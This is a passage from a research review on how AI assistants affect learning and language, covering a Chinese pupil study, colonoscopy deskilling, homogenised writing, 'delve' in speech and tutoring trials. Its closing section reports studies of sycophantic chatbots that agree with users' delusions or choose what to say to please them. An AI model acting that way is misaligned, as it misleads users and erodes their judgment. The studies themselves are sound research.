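*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracks the exam marks of 26,811 individual pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary pupils in one Chinese county, over up to 30 months. It also includes homework marks and completion times for many of them. The pupils reported when they had started using AI. By June 2025 about 80% of them used it, mostly Chinese assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

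The pupils had started in different months, which allowed the researchers to use a staggered-adoption method:

1. They grouped pupils by the month in which they started using AI.
2. For each group, they measured how marks had changed since the month before.
3. They subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who had never used AI.
4. They averaged the results across the groups.

Suppose pupils who started using AI in March averaged 100 in February and 82 in September, while pupils who never used it went from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is −18 − 1, or −19 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' scores equally, such as an easier exam in September.

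The method assumes that without AI, both groups' marks would have changed in the same way. This is plausible because in the ten months before pupils started using AI, their average exam marks differed from non-users' marks by only about 0.2% and followed almost the same trend.

Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Both figures are percentages of the average mark among pupils not yet using AI. The time users spent on each assignment had fallen by 30%, from 64 minutes to 45.

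The starting dates are a weak point, because pupils reported them in a single survey at the end. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody checked that they did. Marks did not begin to fall before the reported start, as they would have if pupils had reported dates that were too late. Some pupils may have registered months before they used AI much, which would make the effect seem to build up more slowly than it did.

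Pupils may also have hidden their AI use. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, cited by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. In the Chinese study, pupils who hid their use would count as non-users and make the estimated loss too small. Probably few did, since self-declared non-users rarely finished their homework as fast as most users.

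The effects of losing interest in school might also be mistaken for effects of AI, because a bored pupil could stop studying and start using an assistant in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had a fall as large as the average user's. Such falls were rare even in 2022 and 2023, when most bored pupils would not yet have had an assistant. Boredom could explain part of the loss for some pupils, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

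### Why the loss looks so large

Monthly exam marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations, about twice the largest loss in the experiments described earlier. If marks follow a bell curve, a fall that large would put an average pupil below about 92% of the others.

Part of the explanation is that the monthly mark is an average over seven or nine subjects. A pupil who is good at maths and poor at history ends up near the middle, so pupils differ less in their averages than in any one subject. The SD of the average is about 15 points, compared with 26 for maths alone. A 20-point fall in the average is therefore about 1.4 SD, while a 22-point fall in maths is only 0.84 SD.

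Even a loss of 0.84 SD is large, given that users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks too. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a study of another county should test them before anyone relies on the exact size of the loss.

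Entrance exam marks took longer to fall. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, marks were 24% lower in the exam for senior high school and 18% lower in the exam for college. These exams cover several years of work, so a recent user has already learned much of the material without AI. Across all users in June 2025, including many who had started recently, the loss was only about 7%. This evidence is weaker than that from monthly exams because pupils rarely take an entrance exam more than once in the data, so the researchers had to use earlier school exams as the baseline.

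The loss per user after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Pupils who had all started in October 2022 recovered by about the same amount, so the improvement doesn't come only from a change in who was using AI. Pupils or teachers may have adapted, but the assistants also improved over this period, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Meanwhile, the number of users rose quickly. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam mark by 3.4% over the first two school years and by 9.9% by June 2025. Few studies estimate effects on a whole population, and this one shows how the total harm can grow even as each user is harmed less.

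### Homework in under 50 minutes

Most of the loss seems to come from pupils outsourcing their work to AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished a typical assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. Their homework marks were about as high as an AI model would get on similar problems, but their exam marks were very low.

The remaining users spent as long on homework as many non-users did. They got better homework marks than those non-users and about the same exam marks. They had been average pupils before they started using AI, so ability doesn't explain why they avoided the loss. But they may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn from an assistant. Making every pupil spend an hour on homework might not protect the others, who could leave the page open and still paste in the answers.

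Free or cheap AI tutors are available in China, yet most of these pupils used general assistants that give quick answers. This fits the first claim in the chain, that users keep the default. Pupils may also have chosen these assistants because they wanted quick answers, in which case changing the default might send some of them to another app.

The usual warning signs were misleading. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to do worse in exams. Parents who looked only at homework would have seen an improvement. A teacher of one subject might not have worried about the fall in exam marks either, because drops that large in a single subject are fairly common even without AI.

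### Who lost most

Strömberg and colleagues also estimated the loss in monthly exams for different groups of users.

| Group | Loss in monthly exam marks |
|---|---|
| Lower secondary (grades 7–9) | 24% |
| Upper secondary (grades 10–12) | 17% |
| Boys | 21.6% |
| Girls | 18.4% |
| Top third before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third before AI | 16% |
| Up to one hour of AI a week | 5% |
| Five hours or more a week | 30% |

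Older students changed most in the ALEKS data, while younger pupils lost most in the Chinese data. These results may be compatible, because the ALEKS figures measure the change in study time across all students, including those who never used AI, while the Chinese figures measure how much users lost. Younger pupils may be less likely to outsource their work but lose more when they do. Chinese teachers told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which would also protect them. Neither study provides much evidence about children under ten.

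Boys used AI for more hours a week than girls, which accounts for 2.7 percentage points of the 3.2-point gap between them. Similar shares of both had started using it.

High-achieving pupils lost most, perhaps because they had been learning more from their homework. The table overstates the gap because it measures everyone's loss against the same overall average. If marks followed a bell curve, the top third would have lost about 22% relative to their own earlier marks, and the bottom third about 18%. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with American undergraduates, by contrast, the weakest students gained least from AI. Strong students may therefore benefit most from using an assistant to study, but also lose most when it replaces their study.

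### Doctors and a polyp detector

The Chinese pupils mostly failed to learn new material, whereas experienced doctors could lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken doctors' skills is the before-and-after study of endoscopists mentioned earlier. The AI in that study was a detector that marks possible growths on the live camera picture, not a chatbot, so the study is evidence about offloading but not about flattery, long answers or other features of conversation.

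*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed the AI detector, which switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after.

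Before they had the detector, the doctors found at least one adenoma (precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the detector was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths.

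Other changes may have contributed. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that each period lasted only three months, so seasonal differences or trends unrelated to AI could have affected the results. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the study covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy department had undergone major changes.

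In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it differently. They suggest that doctors with a reliable detector may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals make sure doctors can still work without the detector. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials.

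A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a detector. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 29.7% before, 31.5% with the detector and 30.0% after its removal. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

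The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the detector's removal ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. In Poland, the adjusted odds were between 11% and 47% lower. The two ranges overlap, although the trials counted different things. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

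The difference may also come from when the researchers tested the doctors. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the detector, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the detector is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detector was on. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for its marks, they might have kept doing so in the same room on days when it was off. Such a habit could fade faster than a lost skill could be relearned.

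Two other studies are also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using a detector, though general experience may have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with a detector later performed better examinations, but it included only six doctors.

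### Particular skills and general abilities

The ALEKS results mostly fit Cash and colleagues' view that people lose the skills they hand over to AI but keep most of their basic abilities. Supervised students did worse on word problems after ChatGPT's release, while their results on graph problems stayed roughly the same. A general decline in mental ability should have lowered their results on both.

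The results from China are harder to explain by lost practice alone. The largest losses were in social sciences such as politics and geography, at 27% on average, compared with 22% in maths and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. But pupils used AI most often for maths (66%) and English (55%), and between 30% and 40% used it for each of the other subjects. If they had lost only the skills they stopped practising, the largest losses should have been in maths and English.

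One possible reason is that pupils learn politics mainly by studying it, whereas they practise Chinese all day. Strömberg and colleagues also suggest that a pupil who missed last month's material may get less out of this month's lessons, and that a pupil who outsources homework may become less able to sustain effort. Weaker study habits or lower motivation would also affect many subjects at once. None of these explanations depends on pupils' memory getting worse, and the study did not measure basic abilities.

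Cash and colleagues base their optimism about basic abilities on research into mental training, not AI use. One review they cite found that any general benefit of training comes mainly from using mental resources more efficiently, not from having more of them. That makes it unlikely that an adult who stops writing their own emails will lose working memory. But even if training doesn't raise an ability, years of disuse might still lower it.

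Children are the most likely exception, because pupils who have an assistant do their homework miss part of the schooling that seems to build these abilities. Researchers could test this in a study like the Chinese one by giving pupils the same memory and attention tests every year, starting before they first use an assistant.

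## Published text and recorded speech: signs of change in a whole population

A closed-book exam shows what pupils can do on their own. Published text covers far more people, but nobody supervised them while they wrote it. If the apologies in Sam's office all began to sound alike, the staff might have picked up an assistant's style, or they might be sending emails that an assistant wrote. Their habits would have changed only if they had picked up the style.

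Speech is a better test than writing, because people in an unplanned conversation have to choose their own words. But text is much easier to collect, so most of the evidence comes from writing.

### A narrower range of writing

The analysis of more than 880,000 texts mentioned earlier comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The paper reports a trend in real texts from before and after ChatGPT's release, and a separate test in which language models rewrote people's texts.

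To measure the trend, the researchers collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local American news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored the complexity of each text, using measures such as the variety of its words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018. A low variance means the texts are similar in complexity.

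To see what changed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they fitted the equation

variance = a + b × (time) + c × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × (time since the release),

where b is the earlier trend, c is any sudden jump and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

| Texts | Earlier trend (b) | Jump at release (c) | Change in trend (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | Falling | None detected | Downwards |
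| Reddit stories | None detected | None detected | Downwards |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large drop | Downwards, barely significant |

Variety fell in all three collections, but it was already falling in the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep. The sudden drop at Patch is hard to attribute to a tool that people took up gradually. A change at Patch itself, such as in who was writing for it, is at least as plausible an explanation. The Patch data also end only a year after the release.

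The researchers also used a detector to estimate what share of each month's text AI had written, and tested whether that share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile, because the statistical model estimates 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

A trend like this could also reflect changes in who is writing. An editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, blogging as telescoper (2026), reports in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that much of the growth in the journal's papers comes from people using AI to produce plausible but flawed articles quickly. If newcomers' papers resemble one another, variety falls even if no established researcher writes differently. Computer science abstracts may also become more alike when more researchers study language models, because they describe similar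 work. On Reddit, a new forum rule or the departure of a few experimental writers could also reduce variety.

Similar complexity is also a narrow kind of similarity. Two stories can have equally varied vocabularies and share no phrases or ideas.

### What rewriting does to a text

The rewriting test avoids these problems because it compares each text with an edited version of itself. Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as rephrasing the text or improving its grammar. The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, with 87% of the embedding similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95.

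However, the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%. In terms of the earlier email example, it was as if the models had moved every text 11% to 29% of the way towards a single style. There were exceptions, such as when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts and their variance rose by 23%, although not statistically significantly.

All three models are old, so these percentages may not hold for current assistants. The newer models that edited students' essays on self-driving cars also shifted the essays in a shared direction, which suggests that the problem did not end with GPT-3.5.

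Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. The researchers trained programs to predict traits such as age group, politics and personality from original texts, then tested them on the rewrites. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about six points on average. For age, which the programs predicted from speeches in the US Congress, it fell from 35 to 26, barely above the 24 expected by chance. After rewriting, the programs also more often misclassified authors as older or as Democrats.

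Some of this loss may have occurred because the programs were trained only on unedited text. Programs trained on rewrites might find other clues. The loss of individual clues can also sound larger than it was. Nature Asia lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. It was already tiny, and this small fall made it statistically insignificant.

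### How much text is AI-assisted

These effects would be noticeable in published text only if many people had assistants rewrite their work. In biomedicine, most researchers now seem to use AI for at least part of a paper.

The usual way to estimate how much published text had AI assistance is to count words that suddenly became common after 2022, such as "underscore", and compare the count with what it would have been without language models. A paper on astronomy that telescoper quotes points out that nobody has been able to observe the second number since November 2022, so every estimate depends on a model of it. The paper estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers had AI assistance.

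Estimates of AI use in biomedical writing depend heavily on the method. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, Kobak and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. According to a Chinese news report, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), the newer method estimates actual use instead of a minimum, and raises the figure for the 2024 abstracts to 31%. Full papers also give authors more places to use an assistant than abstracts do. Measured the same way in both years, the share of full papers with signs of AI rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025.

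Across all disciplines the share is lower. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, analysed 7.3 million articles from four large publishers and estimated that 57% of those from 2025 showed some influence of language models, up from 12% in 2023. Outside science, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, estimated that by late 2024 people had used AI to help write 24% of corporate press releases and 18% of consumer complaints about financial services.

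None of these figures distinguishes a paper that an assistant drafted from one whose grammar it corrected. They also can't fully separate AI use from changed habits, because a researcher who picked up "underscore" from other people's papers and types it unaided still adds to the count.

Most of the increase probably comes from direct use. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports that the share in 2025 was 37% for papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for papers from elsewhere. Biomedical researchers around the world read many of the same papers, so imitation alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap, but people writing in a second language have more reason to use an assistant. Holzwarth and colleagues also found signs of AI in 68% of discussion paragraphs but only 32% of methods paragraphs.

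*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study of 4,820 student reports by Mak and Walasek. They found that the reports' style changed and their tone became more positive after ChatGPT's release. When they had GPT rewrite older reports, several of the same changes appeared.

Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study of 880,000 texts, told Axios in *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who don't use AI start to write more like it. His study did not follow a group of people known to write without AI, so it can't show whether this is true.

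### Changes in scientific prose

Scientific prose has changed, as the amount of assisted writing would suggest. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) analysed 638,937 abstracts published up to April 2026, including 403,247 on artificial intelligence. It used the same kind of equation as Sourati and colleagues, but looked at each feature's average instead of its variance.

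After 2022, authors used longer words in their abstracts, and "across" became steadily more common. Sentences had fewer layers of nested phrases, and the number of layers varied less within each abstract. Different authors' abstracts didn't necessarily become more alike, because an author can write uniform sentences in an unusual style. The changes appeared separately in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, so the rapid growth of AI research can't explain them all. Hubarava and Ineichen still don't attribute them to language models, because other things changed over the same years.

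The evidence of convergence between countries is more direct. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted articles became more similar to American scientific English than comparable articles without signs of AI. The increase was small, ranging from 0.2% in the social sciences to 0.5% in engineering and technology, but no such trend existed before ChatGPT. Assistants' suggestions had a similar effect on Indian writers in the experiment described earlier.

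*More of the same?* (2026) found that the share of papers containing passages close in meaning to recent work was higher in 2025 than in 2015–2020. The study describes language models as a plausible but unproven contributor.

Readers may welcome some of these changes. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that papers written after ChatGPT's release had a less varied vocabulary, but also that people thought text was clearer and more exciting when a language model had improved it.

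### "Delve" in conversation

A scientist who publishes the word "delve" may not have chosen it, so speech is better evidence that people have picked the word up themselves. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for words typical of ChatGPT in speech. To identify these words, they had GPT models edit texts from before ChatGPT and counted which words the models added most, and "delve" ranked first.

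They found that "delve" became more common in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. But lecturers often read from notes, and an assistant may have written the notes. In a revised version of the study, the researchers turned to podcasts and tried to keep only spontaneous conversation:

1. They kept episodes with at least two speakers who took turns.
2. A program trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words scored how spontaneous each episode sounded. It was about 90% accurate.
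3. They kept the 824,634 episodes that scored high enough, or 737,083 hours of audio.

The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words whose use had followed a similar trend in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They chose words that GPT models neither overuse nor underuse, and left out close synonyms of "delve". The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from that estimate.

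| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Six months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

A 44% rise means that if 2 in 100 science podcasts would otherwise have included "delve", nearly 3 in 100 did. The plausible range is wide, from 22% to 63%, but when the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 of the comparison words, none departed as far from its estimate as "delve" did. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell slightly, by 7%.

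The effect extends beyond one word. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common, though many of the individual changes were too uncertain to count as clear evidence. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT was merely reproducing a trend that had already begun.

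Scripted speech may still explain some of the increase. The researchers used the middle of each episode to judge whether the speech was spontaneous, but they seem to have counted words across the whole episode. A host who read out an AI-written introduction and then talked freely could therefore add a "delve" to the count.

An experiment with 496 people avoids this problem. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

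This is good evidence that people can pick up words from an assistant without meaning to, and the effect was about as large as when people talk to each other. But the effect lasted minutes in the experiment, not months. The participants were also describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, so they may have reused words that seemed to belong to it. Together with the podcasts, the experiment makes a change in vocabulary likely, but it gives much less reason to think people have also picked up ways of building sentences or arguments.

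### Avoiding words that sound like AI

By 2026, podcasters were using "delve" less than the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. Newer models also use it less. When editing abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold, while GPT-5 slightly lowered them. Hearing the word less from assistants could explain a return to normal use, but it less easily explains a fall well below normal, because other words that the early GPT models avoided did not become less common in speech. Some speakers probably stopped using "delve" because it had become known as an AI word.

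Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, cites research by Geng and Trotta in which "delve" became less common in scientific writing while less notorious ChatGPT words, such as "significant", continued to rise. Authors may be deleting the giveaway words from text that an assistant wrote, so a fall in "delve" doesn't mean they are using AI less.

Assistants have also led some writers to avoid habits associated with AI. Alex Mahadevan, an AI instructor at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he now tries to avoid em dashes and worries that readers will think AI wrote his work. But in the abstracts that Hubarava and Ineichen studied, the trend in em dashes turned upwards after 2022 in all four fields, so writers who avoid them don't seem to be setting the norm there.

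Avoiding language that sounds like AI does not necessarily make writing more varied either. Mezeklieva had people take turns editing news articles to make them sound more human than a simulated AI, which learned from the previous edits. They kept finding changes to make, but the range of words in the articles steadily narrowed.

### Stable styles and personal ones

In some writing, the new vocabulary has appeared without a loss of variety. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words typical of language models rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text. Of three measures of vocabulary range, one rose and two barely changed.

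This doesn't contradict the finding that texts are becoming more alike. The measures describe the range of words within each article, which can widen even as articles become more similar to each other, as it did for the Indian writers. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures can detect a loss of variety across a large collection.

Personalised assistants could also reverse the trend towards more similar language. In *Language models and language change*, Trott calls this the "nova" hypothesis: each assistant adapts to its user, and people's styles drift apart. Trott thinks most of the evidence so far favours convergence, but warns that the result depends on which people and which models researchers compare. For example, a million members of one forum may already write alike, and a single model can write in many styles if users ask for them.

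The evidence is also weighted towards the first 18 months or so after ChatGPT's release, when most users talked to the same model, GPT-3.5. The Reddit stories and abstracts in the study by Sourati and colleagues stop in November 2024. People now use many more models, so a single style may have been more likely to spread then than it is now. But the tests of rival assistants described earlier found that they often give very similar answers.

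To find out whether people's own writing has changed, researchers need texts they know were written without AI. Fitterer and colleagues suggest collecting new writing under controlled conditions and comparing it with writing from before language models. Schools may already have such texts in the essays pupils write by hand in supervised exams. If essays on similar questions have become more alike since 2022, assistants have probably influenced how pupils write on their own, though researchers would need to rule out changes in teaching.

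## Trials of other defaults: what happens when the assistant behaves differently

If an assistant's defaults weaken people's skills or make them overconfident, changing the defaults should reduce the harm. Researchers have tested this mostly in schools.

### Hints instead of answers

The best-known trial is the Turkish experiment described at the start. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students maths problems to practise. One group used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

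| Group | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These differences are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50.

The safeguards in GPT Tutor therefore removed most or all of the harm, but it isn't clear which one. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and PsyPost reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to solve the problem for students, so some of the difference between the groups could come from students copying GPT Base's mistakes.

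A current model would get nearly all of these problems right. That would remove the copied mistakes, but it would also make copying more rewarding. In the repeated fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 had the correct solutions in advance, and people who had used it still did slightly worse afterwards, so an assistant can harm later performance without giving wrong answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of university studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, though both are now old.

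GPT Tutor also didn't teach students more than their textbooks did, though it greatly improved their practice marks. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had better results with physics undergraduates. Each student took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, judging by a test straight afterwards. The class was a demanding comparison because students already worked through problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. One of Kestin's co-authors told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was "very, very well taught". According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared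 for the class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

The Harvard trial shows that a carefully prepared tutor can teach well, but not how much of the gain came from making students try first, because nobody in the trial used an ordinary assistant. Strömberg and colleagues point out that Harvard students are highly motivated, while most of the AI users in their Chinese records seemed to be outsourcing homework.

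### Help after a mistake

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Tennessee in March 2026, with more than 6,000 middle-school students. The students spent one maths lesson practising topics such as fractions on NUMI, a learning platform the researchers had built. Chance decided two things about each student's version:

1. Whether it had an AI tutor. After a mistake, the tutor led the student through the solution in steps. Students without it could read a worked solution.
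2. Whether it had a mastery rule. Under this rule, students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

The reasoning was that a student who can skip ahead has little use for an explanation. Copying an answer doesn't help much if the student must also get the next question right.

The tutor made students slower but more accurate. In the first exercise, they spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question and completed about one question fewer. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. By contrast, the mastery rule alone got students to practise more and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no clear gain in a test a week later.

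Students who had both the mastery rule and the AI tutor did best, scoring about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised than students with the mastery rule alone. The difference was only marginally significant and was the most favourable of several comparisons, so it could easily be chance. It was also about as large as the gain from practising a topic at all, which suggests that one lesson taught students very little with or without the tutor. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the benefit appeared mainly on the easiest questions. Oreopoulos told the reporters that he didn't want to claim AI would be "the game changer that we hope it is".

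A trial in Taipei suggests that how a tutor chooses practice problems matters, as well as how it behaves in the chat. In the trial, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python to high-school students for five months. All the students had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort. For a randomly chosen half, the platform also picked each practice problem, using the student's chats and attempts to judge what they could manage. The other half worked through a fixed sequence.

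Students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 SD higher in the final written exam, which all students took without AI. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, after exclusions for dropping out, cheating and other reasons. Since everyone had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped. The course certificate also counted towards college applications, so these students had a reason to put up with a tutor that made them work.

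### When students don't ask

Students with less to gain may ignore a good tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students were behind in maths and already attended extra lessons. Randomly chosen year groups spent those lessons on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other year groups had their usual extra lessons, often with different maths software.

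Khanmigo asked questions and gave hints instead of answers. Students could open it for free with one click from any exercise. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy practice without AI.

The tutor may have added so little partly because students didn't use it much. In the second year, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what the messages contained.

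| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because Khanmigo's questions invited them. But students rarely started a discussion about something they didn't understand.

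Until 29 January 2026, Khan Academy students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo. From that day, it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, either overall or after mistakes. They could only compare usage before and after the change, so something else might have hidden an increase, though a large one should still have been visible.

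By default, the tutor's window used to be closed, and the tutor waited for the student to write. Khan Academy changed only the first of these defaults. In the NUMI trial, the tutor started helping after a mistake without the student having to ask. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to become active during practice, but that version reached the schools in Oreopoulos and Low's trial too late to be tested.

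### Study modes

ChatGPT's study mode depends even more on the user's initiative. A student has to know it exists, turn it on and leave it on when the questions become tiresome. Anthropic and Google also introduced similar modes in 2025. Anthropic's learning mode asks students how they would approach a problem, and Google's Guided Learning breaks a subject into steps and checks whether the student has understood them. Both launched as options alongside the ordinary assistant, which would still write the whole answer.

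None of the three companies seems to have published figures for how many people use these modes, or a trial of their effect on learning. The tutors in the school trials resemble these modes, but students in those trials couldn't switch to an ordinary assistant in the same window.

The students who turn on a study mode may be those who need it least. In the repeated fractions experiment, only about a quarter of the people with an assistant asked mainly for hints. If only those people chose a study mode, it would change almost nothing, because those who wanted answers would still get them.

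Oreopoulos and Low describe the same problem with older educational software. Advantaged families use a disproportionate share of optional resources, and the best results often come from a small minority of heavy users. Struggling students are the least likely to seek help unprompted, because the effort comes now and the benefit is distant and uncertain.

Students may also fail to notice that they need another mode. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students in the Turkish trial who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A student who has just finished a page of correct answers has little reason to look for a setting that makes the work harder.

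### Less flattery

Reducing flattery takes less effort from users, because the company can do it through hidden instructions or further training. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation, reported in October 2026, in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. If 40 in every 100 replies had gone along with delusions before, about 10 still would.

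The simulation shows that a few words can have a large effect on an assistant, but not how real people would respond. Delusions are also an easier case than most quarrels, because there is usually a plain fact the assistant can rely on. After the meeting with Sam, the same instruction might lead the assistant to raise a fair or an unfair objection.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates the user as well. The user updates their beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, but the chatbot sometimes chooses what to tell them to please them. The more often it does so, the more often the user becomes confident of something false. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. A flattering chatbot also does more harm than one that merely makes things up, so correcting false statements wouldn't be enough.

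There is some evidence from people too. In the number-rule experiment described earlier, people did far better with examples chosen without regard to their guesses than with an ordinary assistant. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found only small differences between a flattering AI and a neutral one. An impartial default may help users more when they are trying to discover something than when they have already made up their minds about a quarrel.

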